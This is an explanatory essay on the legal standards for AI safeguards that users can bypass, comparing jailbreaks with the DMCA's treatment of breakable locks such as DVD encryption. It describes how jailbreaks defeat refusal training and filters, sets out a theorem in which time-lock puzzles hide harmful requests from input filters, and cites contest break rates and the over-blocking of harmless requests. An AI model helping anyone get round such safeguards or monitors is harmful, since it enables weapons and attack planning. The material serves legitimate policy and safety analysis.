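# What legal standard should apply to AI safeguards that users can bypass?

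## What model safeguards do, how they fail, and what the law can ask about them

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Some of what they learn could be used to cause harm, such as information about pathogens, toxic chemicals or weaknesses in computer networks. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests and add further checks. Users still get past these safeguards, and a way of doing so is called a jailbreak.

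Courts and legislators have long made rules about breakable protections on films, company databases and medicine bottles. They did not write those rules with language models in mind, and whether any of them fits depends partly on what the models' safeguards do, why they fail and how often.

### How the layers work

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model's initial training on text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but not a fixed rule. The model contains no list of forbidden subjects that a programmer could inspect, and it usually retains the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses.

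A filter, or classifier, is a separate program, usually much smaller than the model. An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either can block the exchange. Monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers are also in use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research group FAR.AI.

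Developers can also monitor activity across many conversations. If one account repeatedly returns to the same dangerous subject, the developer can warn the user or close the account, so monitoring may help even after the model has given a harmful answer. Developers may limit access by verifying identities, reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted users, or releasing a new model to a small group first.

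Developers can intervene earlier still, by leaving dangerous material out of the training text. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that removing research that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also removes material that helps people develop vaccines. The model may also piece together the missing information from harmless sources. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a policy research institute, also counts testing before release as a safeguard practice, because the results shape both the release and the protections that go with it.

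Developers combine these measures because each one misses some harmful requests. If refusal training and a filter each stop nine in ten harmful requests, and they fail independently, one in a hundred gets through. Often they don't fail independently, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. The true figure is then between one in a hundred and one in ten. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test their safeguards both individually and together, since a combination can have weaknesses that don't appear in any single part.

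Developers tend to add safeguards as models become more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch says the company responded with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Which safeguards are in place also depends on how a developer distributes the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls all of them. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy without the company's filters, monitoring or access limits, and only the safeguards trained into the weights remain.

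### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much harmful behavior they unlock. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to answer one kind of question it should have declined, but the model still refuses related ones. A universal jailbreak is reusable and unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as chemical weapons.

The difference matters because serious misuse usually requires more than one answer. Someone trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps and with any problems that arise. Finding a new jailbreak for every question takes much longer and gives the developer's monitors many more chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes the need to keep finding new ones, and once its finder shares it, others can use it too.

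### Why no safeguard holds completely

*Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, says that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place, because these systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Ordinary software accepts a limited set of commands, and a programmer can decide what each should do, but a language model accepts anything a person can write, and the same sentence may come from a toxicologist or a poisoner. Developers can train and test on only a sample of what users will send, so an attacker needs to find just one input outside that sample that gets past the safeguards.

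*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how, in spring 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four major platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and for building an explosive. GAO called the plans feasible, and each platform took under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a blog post that relies on GAO's summary page. Half a day's work by government investigators is more than casual use involves, but a determined person could probably do the same.

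### A theoretical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some possible models, no filter of a certain kind can close the gap.

Ball and colleagues consider a powerful model that nobody fully trusts, with an input filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. The filter has to let innocent prompts through nearly always, since otherwise it could do its job by blocking everything. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a fixed, large amount of computation. In their version, opening the puzzle means computing r^(2^t) modulo n by squaring a number t times in a row, where n is the product of two primes that only the sender knows. Without the primes there is no known shortcut, and running many computers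 in parallel does not help. If t is set so that the model has time to finish but the filter does not, only the model can read a harmful request sealed this way inside ordinary-looking text.

If the filter cannot distinguish the sealed requests from innocent prompts, it must accept both at practically the same rate. A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts will also accept about 99% of sealed requests.

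Other theorems in the paper relax some of the conditions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result holds against any filter that runs at a feasible speed, even one as fast as the model or faster. For output filters, Ball and colleagues construct a case in which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

The theorem establishes only that there are models no such filter can protect. The proof supplies one, a model specially built to find the hidden puzzle, solve it and obey the contents. Ball and colleagues concede that it may look contrived, but reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that cost over $60 million. That is a fair warning against relying on filters alone, but the theorem gives no failure rate for any model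 on sale. It also doesn't cover refusal training, which works inside the model, or monitors that read the model's internal activity. A filter as powerful as the model escapes the main theorem, but it takes as much computing power to run as the model and must itself be trusted. Account monitoring and access limits need not depend on understanding the prompt. The proof also doesn't rule out a filter that stops nearly every attack people actually try.

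Lawmakers could require an external filter to be good, but a requirement that it be unbreakable on every model would be impossible to meet under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### The cost of refusing too much

The filter in that proof could stop every attack by rejecting every prompt, and real developers can likewise stop more attacks by rejecting more prompts. The main drawback of stricter safeguards is over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests. If a service receives a million requests a day, a hundred of them dangerous, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it turns away about 10,000 harmless requests to catch at most a hundred dangerous ones. The people it turns away will tend to be those with a good reason to ask about dangerous things, such as nurses, chemistry teachers and network defenders.

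Researchers measure over-blocking with harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The test set on Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page has 450 prompts and pairs harmless ones like this with unsafe lookalikes, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. The lab marks the set as saturated, which suggests that strong models have little room left to improve on it. Cases are harder when the harmless and harmful requests actually overlap. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether safeguards in national security and public safety can withstand misuse and still let ordinary users get helpful information.

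### What the failure rates measure

Gray Swan is a security company that pays members of the public to break AI models. Its new contest offers $300,000 in prize money, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists current failure rates for many models. On chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons, it is 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon.

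Each number is the chance that a safeguard breaks within one jailbreak attempt. The 1.4% figure doesn't measure the share of all harmful requests that GPT-6.2 Astra answers, because most people who ask for something harmful don't use a jailbreak. It also doesn't measure the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts at rate p would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, which passes one half after about 50 attempts at 1.4% and after about 12 at 5.7%. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures and so need fewer attempts, but they may also lose their accounts and have to stop.

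Gray Swan's contest results show the same thing with real people. In one set of figures, covering 26 models, 4,508 participants broke a safeguard in only 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts, yet 1,179 of them, roughly a quarter, succeeded at least once. Break rates also varied widely between models. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, they ranged from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates don't show how many of the breaks were universal, which would be the most useful thing to know.

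It also matters whether the attacker gets one message or a whole conversation. Several widely used safety benchmarks stop after a single message. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report by Cisco, which sells security products, says these benchmarks systematically understate the risk from an attacker who continues the conversation. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include both single-message and multi-message attacks.

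The Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, and gives refusals more weight (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It draws on five evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS and a test of whether refusals hold under common attack methods. A high score therefore indicates a good balance between refusing and answering, but readers cannot derive a break rate from it. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment.

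Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models locally without safety filters, as a motivated attacker would. A closed model's score can therefore reflect all of its developer's safeguards, while an open model's score reflects little beyond its training. A company that puts good filters around an open model may have better protection than the score suggests.

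### Three legal questions behind one word

Whether a safeguard that fails in 1.4% of attacks is "effective" can depend on which of three legal questions the word refers to.

When the legal question is whether a user may be punished for breaking a safeguard, the quality of the safeguard matters little. Anti-circumvention law, which legislators wrote for digital locks on copyrighted works, counts a lock as effective if it works in ordinary use, even if someone has broken it. This is sensible, because a ban that covered only unbreakable locks would never apply to anyone. Even the last-place entry in Gray Swan's contest, at 11.4%, might count as effective under that test, if the statute covered AI safeguards at all.

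A person harmed after a user bypasses a safeguard may sue the developer, and the user's wrongdoing does not by itself decide whether the developer is liable. Liability depends largely on reasonable care and foreseeable misuse. Reasonable care is what a sensible developer would have done given the risk and the burden of precautions, including over-blocking. Foreseeable misuse is wrong use of a product that its maker should have expected and designed for. Public contests have produced thousands of jailbreaks, so a developer will struggle to argue that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable, though a particular one may be. It would be odd to treat a narrow jailbreak that took a specialist weeks of work the same as a universal one that had circulated for months while the developer did nothing.

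Causation is also hard to establish. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found safeguards "wildly uneven" across models and expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several others. A developer might then argue that its own failure changed nothing, because a model with weaker safeguards would have given the same help.

A safeguard good enough to meet its maker's own legal duty is better called adequate than effective. A weak filter may be effective enough to make bypassing it unlawful and still fall well short of what its maker owed to the people who got hurt.

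A regulator can decide whether the product may be on the market at all, before anyone has come to harm and for all users at once, without tracing an injury to a particular answer. Break rates are most useful for this decision, because a rule can name a test and a tolerated level of failure. Someone still has to decide who runs the test, how persistently they try to break the safeguards, and how many refusals of harmless requests are too many. Ball and colleagues describe Article 9 of the EU's AI Act as requiring an effective risk management system for high-risk AI. It would be strange to give "effective" its copyright meaning here, since a system that holds only against people who make no effort to defeat it does little about deliberate misuse. A regulator also has options that a court deciding a damages claim usually lacks, such as limiting a model to vetted users or making the developer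 fix a jailbreak before sales resume.

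## DVD encryption: why a broken lock can still be "effective" in law

The rule that a lock can be effective even after someone has broken it comes from a lawsuit over DVDs. Eight film studios encrypted their discs, a Norwegian teenager helped write a program that decrypted them, and an American hacker magazine put the program on its website. The magazine's lawyers argued that such a weak lock could not be "effective". The court rejected this argument, and copyright owners have relied on the DVD rulings ever since, most recently in lawsuits against companies that train AI on music and video.

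### The lock and the program that broke it

Videotape loses quality each time it is copied, but a digital copy loses nothing, so the studios wanted a lock in place before they sold films on DVD. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System, or CSS, as the trial judge, Kaplan, recounted in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). CSS scrambles the picture and sound files on a disc, and unscrambling them takes a set of keys, some on the disc and some in the player. Manufacturers licensed the player keys for only an administrative fee of one million yen, then about $9,200, for each category of product, but they had to keep the keys secret and build players that could show a film without copying it. The first discs went on sale in 1997. By the time of the trial, the studios had released more than 4,000 films this way, and over five million American households owned a player.

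In September 1999, fifteen-year-old Jon Johansen and two people he knew only online produced DeCSS, a free program that decrypted DVDs encrypted with CSS. The studios' expert tried it on a store-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle*. Decryption took 20 to 45 minutes, and the result looked practically identical to the original. Hundreds of websites soon offered the program, including the site of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, whose publisher, Eric Corley, posted DeCSS in November 1999 with an article about it.

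The studios sued in January 2000. Kaplan ordered Corley to take the program down until the trial. Corley complied but maintained a list of links to other sites that offered it, nearly 500 of them by July, and called this "electronic civil disobedience".

The studios relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. The section bans breaking certain digital locks on copyrighted works and supplying the public with tools made for breaking them. The second ban was the relevant one, since nobody accused Corley of decrypting a film. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had used DeCSS to decrypt a film and then sent it over the internet, but they didn't need any because supplying the tool was itself unlawful.

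### The argument that a weak lock is no lock

CSS used a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion combinations, few by the standards of the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that could search all the keys of a 56-bit cipher, which has 65,536 times as many.

Section 1201 protects a lock only if it "effectively controls access" to a work. Corley's side argued that a cipher this weak did not effectively control anything. That argument has some support in ordinary English, since few people would call a lock effective once it had been broken.

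Kaplan called the argument "indefensible as a matter of law". He began with the statute's text, in which Congress had defined the phrase without mentioning strength. A CSS disc does not open without the keys, and the only lawful way to get them is to get a license or buy a licensed player. In his view, that was enough to meet the definition, whether or not the encryption was strong.

Kaplan found the same idea in the legislative history. According to a House Judiciary Committee analysis, a technology passes the test if, in ordinary operation, it "actually works in the defined ways to control access". The Commerce Committee gave encryption and scrambling as examples of measures that pass in its report, although it was well known that both can often be undone.

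Kaplan also thought that reading "effectively" to mean "successfully" would "gut the statute". A lock would lose its legal protection as soon as somebody broke it, just when its owner needed that protection.

This last argument is a good one, but it shows only that Congress could not sensibly have required an unbreakable lock, not that it had to protect every lock, however flimsy. A statute could cover only locks that take a specialist some effort to defeat, which would still include plenty of breakable ones. The wording of the definition rules out that middle position.

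The ruling on "effective" also had less of a test on appeal than its fame suggests. Corley's lawyers seem to have dropped the weak-cipher argument by the end of the trial, and it was not among the arguments about the statute that they took to the appeals court. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the judges described Kaplan's answer to it but had no need to rule on the point themselves. Corley argued instead that the statute left room for fair use, that it preserved free speech, and that anyone who buys a DVD has the owner's authority to view it. The court rejected all three readings. On the last, it held that permission to watch a disc is not permission to decrypt it. (Norwegian courts, applying a different law, acquitted Johansen in 2003, largely because he had bought the discs he decrypted.)

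Most of the appeal concerned the First Amendment. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, but held that Congress may restrict what a program does when it runs. The judges reasoned that Congress could likewise ban skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys had a slogan on them. They affirmed the order against Corley in full.

### The definition, piece by piece

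The definition is one sentence in section 1201(a)(3)(B) of title 17 of the United States Code, and each part of it matters.

A measure must work "in the ordinary course of its operation", so a court judges the lock in normal use, with nobody attacking it. Kaplan therefore considered how CSS behaves when DeCSS or a similar program is not running. Evidence that an attack succeeded is irrelevant to this part of the definition.

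In that normal state, the measure must be one that "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment". A password is information, and decryption is a process. Because the statute says "requires", a measure is not a lock in the statutory sense if the work opens just as well without the password or the decryption.

The information or process must come "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated programs off its search results pages, and it sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for collecting those results. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page reports that a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026, with leave to refile, because Google had not set out license terms to show that the owners of the material on those pages had authorized the lock. Reddit did better with a suit over the same system, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's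 *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). It could point to its user agreement and to a contract requiring Google to guard Reddit's content against unauthorized access. The owner need not have approved the particular lock, but someone with rights in the material must have authorized its protection.

Finally, the user must need these things "to gain access to the work", meaning a work protected by copyright. A lock on a bank balance or a list of bare facts falls outside the definition, however strong the lock is.

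A plaintiff who proves that a lock is effective still has to prove that somebody circumvented it. Section 1201 defines circumvention separately, as decrypting a work or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the lock without the copyright owner's authority. Defendants have sometimes won on circumvention after losing on effectiveness.

### Access controls and copy controls

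Section 1201 covers two kinds of lock. An access control keeps people from getting at a work, while a copy control stops people who have access from copying it or otherwise infringing the owner's rights. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), supplying tools to defeat either kind is unlawful, and so is breaking an access control, but breaking a copy control is not, although what the person does next may infringe copyright.

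Because the statute protects access controls more strongly, owners have a reason to describe their locks as access controls, and perhaps to build them that way. Reese (2003), a law professor writing soon after the DVD case, suggested that owners might prefer access controls for this reason.

Many locks control both access and copying. The Copyright Office uses the DVD lock, CSS, as its example, though the evidence in Corley's case was less clear. Defense experts testified that CSS does nothing to stop someone from duplicating a disc with its encryption intact. The Second Circuit conceded in a footnote that some other feature of licensed players might have blocked copying instead. Either way, DeCSS got around the protection. In the Reddit case, by contrast, the judge treated SearchGuard as only an access control, Loeb & Loeb report, because it doesn't control what people do with the content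 once they have it. Reddit therefore lost its claim about tools for defeating copy controls.

### A lock on one door of an open house

Since a lock's strength doesn't matter, defendants have had more success arguing that the lock doesn't keep the public from accessing the work. The leading case is *Lexmark v. Static Control*, which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided in 2004. Lexmark's printers exchanged an authentication code with the toner cartridge, so only Lexmark's cartridges would work. Static Control sold chips that let other makers' cartridges pass the check. Lexmark claimed the check controlled access to the copyrighted software inside the printer.

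The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory without going through the check. The judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock, and reasoned that a measure that "leaves another route wide open" does not control access.

Other appeals courts have since applied the idea, as Saylor (2026) explained in *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Suno Inc*. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered software that kept cheating programs off the servers of the online game *World of Warcraft*. Players could open the game's code, pictures and sounds on their own computers without logging in, so the software did not control access to those. It did effectively control access to the live game, which exists only while a player is connected, and the seller of a cheating program was liable for that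 part. In *Digital Data Systems v. Petrolink* (2020), the Fifth Circuit considered a drilling database whose own interface required a USB key. A free program could open the database without the key, and the claim failed.

Lexmark's claim failed because its customers could read the printer's memory in the product as Lexmark sold it. DeCSS also gave people a way in, and anyone could download it for free, but it existed only because somebody had broken the lock. If that counted as open access, every well-publicized break would make the next one lawful.

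### A sign that asks people to keep out

Many websites carry a file named robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that automated programs should leave alone. Most reputable programs obey it, but unlike even a weak lock, it does not block access. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and IGN, alleged that OpenAI's web crawler had ignored these files while collecting articles to train its models, and that this was circumvention.

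Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed the circumvention claim. The judge wrote that a robots.txt file controls access to a website no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler needs no key and performs no process to get in; it only has to disregard the request. OpenAI had therefore not circumvented anything, because ignoring an instruction does not disable an access control.

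Ziff Davis then sought to amend its complaint, alleging that crawlers obey robots.txt files by default and that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its own to stop doing so. Judge Stein refused the amendment three days after his first ruling. Even if crawlers across the industry usually complied, the files still had an effect only if a crawler's maker chose to respect them, so they remained requests rather than requirements.

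Stein distinguished *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, a 2007 case in Pennsylvania where a robots.txt file had counted as a technological measure. In that case, a website archive honored the file by refusing to show visitors the pages it covered, so those visitors faced a real barrier. The judge in that case had warned against treating robots.txt files in general as locks.

A file that most reputable crawlers obey may well keep out more traffic than a cipher that anyone can defeat with a free download. Only the cipher counts as "effective", because the legal definition depends on the type of measure rather than how many people it stops.

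### A password page and a written notice

Suppose a photographer sells subscriptions to an online gallery of her copyrighted pictures, which visitors can see only by entering a password. In ordinary operation, the gallery therefore requires information to give access to the works. That information comes with her authority, as copyright owner, because she issues the passwords. The gallery meets every part of the definition, and it would still do so if the password were "1234" and half the visitors guessed it.

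Suppose the website also serves the same pictures at a second address that requires no password. The password page is as well made as before, but like the locked back door in *Lexmark*, it doesn't control access.

The outcome is less certain if a subscriber lends a friend her password. The password page is still an effective lock, but the friend has opened it in the normal way. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that using someone else's valid password is not circumvention. Saylor followed that view, while a California court took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). The case is easier when someone bypasses the password page. The Copyright Office lists bypassing the password protection on a music streaming service as an example of what the statute bans.

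Finally, suppose the photographer replaces the password with a notice at the top of the page asking everyone except subscribers to leave. A stranger can read on without supplying any information or going through any process. The notice therefore "requires" neither for access and doesn't meet the definition, even if nearly everyone obeys it. The photographer may have other claims against the stranger, perhaps for breach of contract, but none under section 1201.

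### The treaty and the European version

The word "effective" comes from Article 11 of the World Intellectual Property Organization's Copyright Treaty, adopted in December 1996, which obliges member countries to provide legal remedies against the circumvention of "effective technological measures". The treaty leaves each country to define "effective", and the American and European legislatures wrote different definitions.

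The European Union's definition of "effective" is in Article 6(3) of Directive 2001/29. Like the American definition, it begins with technology that "in the normal course of its operation" is designed to prevent or restrict acts the rightholder has not authorized, but it covers access controls and copy controls together. It treats a measure as effective when the rightholder controls use of the work through a process such as encryption "which achieves the protection objective". Section 1201 has no equivalent of that last phrase, which could refer to whether the measure works in practice.

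Two men who wanted to test Finland's new copyright law published a program for decrypting CSS and reported themselves to the police. The Helsinki District Court acquitted them in May 2007, concluding that CSS was no longer effective because free programs for decrypting DVDs had been widely available online since 1999. The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2008, so the acquittal has little standing as law.

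The District Court's reasoning had some merit. When anyone can download the program, a ban on publishing one more copy protects very little, and the people it catches may be mostly hobbyists. Kaplan faced the same difficulty in New York, since DeCSS was already on hundreds of sites, but he hoped that an order against Corley would at least deter others. Under the Finnish rule, though, each person who spreads the program weakens the case against the next. Once enough people have broken the law, it no longer applies to anyone, so lawbreakers benefit when many others quickly do the same.

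The EU's highest court took a view closer to the American one in *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014). Nintendo's consoles and game cartridges exchanged encrypted information, and a console would not run a game that failed this check. PC Box sold equipment that bypassed the check. It argued that its customers wanted to run independent software and that Nintendo was using the check to shut out competition. The court held that such a system can qualify as an effective technological measure and remarked in passing that its effectiveness need not be absolute.

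The judges did ask the national court for a comparison that has no place in Kaplan's analysis. It was to consider whether Nintendo could have used a different measure that interfered less with lawful activities and gave comparable protection, taking account of the cost and practicality of each. It was also to consider how often people actually used PC Box's equipment for piracy. Under European law, courts therefore assess the quality of a lock to some extent, but more for whether it blocks too much than for whether it is too weak.

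### YouTube's rolling cipher

Since January 2026, American judges have been applying the DVD rulings to YouTube. Every video there has a page address, which the public sees, and a separate address for the media file. YouTube scrambles the file address with a rolling cipher, a method that it changes periodically. Free tools can still download the files. AI companies have allegedly used such tools to gather training data, and the owners of the music and videos say that this broke an access control.

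In *Cordova v. Huneault*, the first of the year's rulings and one that did not involve AI, one YouTuber sued another over clips in reaction videos. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi accepted that YouTube's rolling cipher could "effectively control access" to videos that anyone may watch for free. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, objected that section 1201 was displacing copyright law for public content. The worry is reasonable because section 1201 has no general fair use exception. An owner who adds a thin technical layer to public material may therefore gain rights that copyright alone would not provide.

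Record companies have made the same claim against two AI music generators. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Uncharted Labs, Inc*, Hellerstein (2026) let the claim proceed in April against the company behind Udio. The judge held that whether the cipher controls access or only copying would depend on how it works, and that the complaint didn't explain this well enough to decide the question.

Saylor gave a fuller answer in August, in the case against Suno. Suno had acknowledged downloading audio from YouTube. Its main defense was that the cipher can't be an access control when anybody can play the recordings without paying. Saylor replied that whether access is free doesn't matter. If film studios had given away a licensed player with every disc, CSS would still have been an access control, because viewers would still have had to use the player. Suno could not rely on *Lexmark* either, because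 nobody had suggested another ready way to access the recordings.

Suno can still argue that the downloading tools go through YouTube's own process, much as someone using a borrowed password does, rather than bypassing it. Judge Saylor wanted evidence before deciding whether the tools do one, the other, or something in between. Similar claims have gone forward against Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), and against TikTok's owner, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage judges take the facts in a complaint as true, so these rulings establish only that the cipher could be an access control.

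An appeal that might settle the question has been pending for years. Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos, sued the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) in 2020 for a declaration that it was not breaking section 1201. A Connecticut court ruled against it in 2022 (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). On appeal, Yout (2025) argued that YouTube "employs no access controls", because anyone with an internet connection can watch. The RIAA answered that the right to watch a stream does not include the right to download the file. The Second Circuit heard argument in February 2024 (Law360, *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*), and Hellerstein noted in April 2026 that the appeal was still pending. Saylor's August review of appellate decisions on access controls cited none in *Yout*, so the court does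 not seem to have ruled since.

Suno and Udio both based their arguments on the difference between access and copying. Neither relied on the cipher's weakness, although free, well-known tools can defeat it. More than 25 years after *Reimerdes*, arguing that a cipher is weak is unlikely to help a defendant.

### What the lockmaker owes

Section 1201's fault-based rules apply only to people who break the lock or supply the tools. An owner can recover between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving loss. Someone who breaks the law willfully and for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offense. The exceptions also depend on what the person was doing and why. They cover activities such as encryption research and authorized security testing, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exceptions for people who need to get past a lock for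 a lawful purpose. Corley did not qualify for any of the exceptions.

In this scheme, the word "effective" identifies the locks that people must leave alone, using a test that a programmer or a publisher can apply in advance, without guessing how strong a judge will think the encryption is. A low threshold suits that purpose because if people could lawfully break any lock they considered too weak, they would all have to assess the encryption themselves, and most would decide in their own favor.

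Section 1201 didn't require the studios to encrypt their films well, or at all. When Congress wanted an industry to use a particular technology, it said so directly, as in another subsection that requires makers of analog video recorders to build in particular copy controls. Nobody in the case had to decide whether choosing a 40-bit key was sensible or careful, so Kaplan's finding that CSS was effective doesn't mean that it was.

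Congress could safely leave out a requirement that locks work well because the studios themselves would lose money if theirs failed. Pirated copies would reduce their sales, and replacing CSS might have made every existing player obsolete, so they had good reason to care how well it worked. When a lock's failure harms someone else, as it can with a leaked customer database or a jailbroken model, its maker has less reason to care, and section 1201 imposes no duty to make up for that weaker incentive.

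## Two attempts to treat AI safeguards as protected locks

Congress wrote section 1201 with films, music and software in mind, but since 2024 two groups with opposite interests have argued that it may cover AI safeguards. Researchers who test models for harmful behavior asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption because they worried that bypassing a safeguard might count as breaking a lock. The Office told them that section 1201 probably didn't apply to their methods. Microsoft sued people who had allegedly sold access to its image generator with the safeguards bypassed, and accused them of violating section 1201. It won a court order, but apparently the court didn't rule on whether the section applied.

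### The researchers' request

The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) covers the three-yearly round of exemptions that ended in October 2024. In that round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption that would let people study bias in generative AI models. Supporters wanted it to cover all "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for discriminatory, infringing, toxic or otherwise unwanted output. They included the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research; HackerOne, a company that arranges for outsiders to look for security flaws; and a group of academics.

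Researchers feared losing their accounts and being sued. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) quotes a team that ran only a small experiment on Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated jailbreak attempts put the team's account at risk. It also describes a researcher who reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

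The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the DVD lock CSS, was one of the opponents. It worried that an exemption for AI research might extend to disc players and televisions that contain AI. It also argued, in effect, that AI safeguards are not locks, because bypassing a model's guardrails gives a person no more access to a copyrighted work than before.

At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), officials asked the petition's supporters which protected works and which locks they meant. The officials never got a very clear answer, and this counted against the petition.

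### What the Register found

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption. The researchers wanted to test services that run on a company's own servers, and an exemption would not have stopped the company from closing their accounts. She also thought that section 1201 probably didn't cover their work, so they didn't need an exemption. If the section did apply, all four fair use factors would favor them.

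She reached that view after going through the measures the supporters had listed. Logins came closest to the DVD lock. She called a system that demands a password or an API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer's software, "a paradigmatic example" of an effective access control. But the researchers were opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's, not proposing to hack a login, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.

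Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, did not count as effective. The statute describes a measure that requires users to supply something, but a rate limit only requires them to limit how many requests they send. Researchers who space out their requests are complying with the limit anyway.

She divided the safeguards into external filters, hidden instructions that a service adds to each prompt, and "alignment training", which includes refusal training. She concluded that none of the three effectively controls access to a work. In ordinary operation, a user needs no information, process or treatment to get an answer, and "a near infinite variety of prompts" will get through.

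Perlmutter added that even if safeguards did count as effective, a jailbreak prompt did not seem to circumvent them. The system handles it like any other prompt, and the record contained no evidence that the prompt removes, deactivates or impairs the safeguard as a technical measure. The user has defeated the safeguard's purpose, and any penalty comes from how the company reads its terms of service. She was a little less sure about the most technical kind of jailbreak prompt in the record, which she called the closest to traditional circumvention, but thought the law might not cover it either. She also doubted that a claim could succeed against someone whose retraining weakens a model's refusals, partly because harmless retraining can accidentally weaken them too.

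One of her footnotes gives failure rates. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content. In a test of 200 requests, an Nvidia toolkit blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful ones and 2 to 5% of the helpful ones. The 60% figure bears on the legal definition because it describes ordinary operation, and a filter that misses most of its targets when nobody is attacking it is hardly keeping anything in. The figure is old, though, and her conclusion would be weak if it depended on filters staying that bad.

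### How far the finding goes

Several groups described the outcome as a partial victory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* told researchers that common techniques "alone do not violate" section 1201, and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* said the decision stated this "clearly". Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reported the same conclusion.

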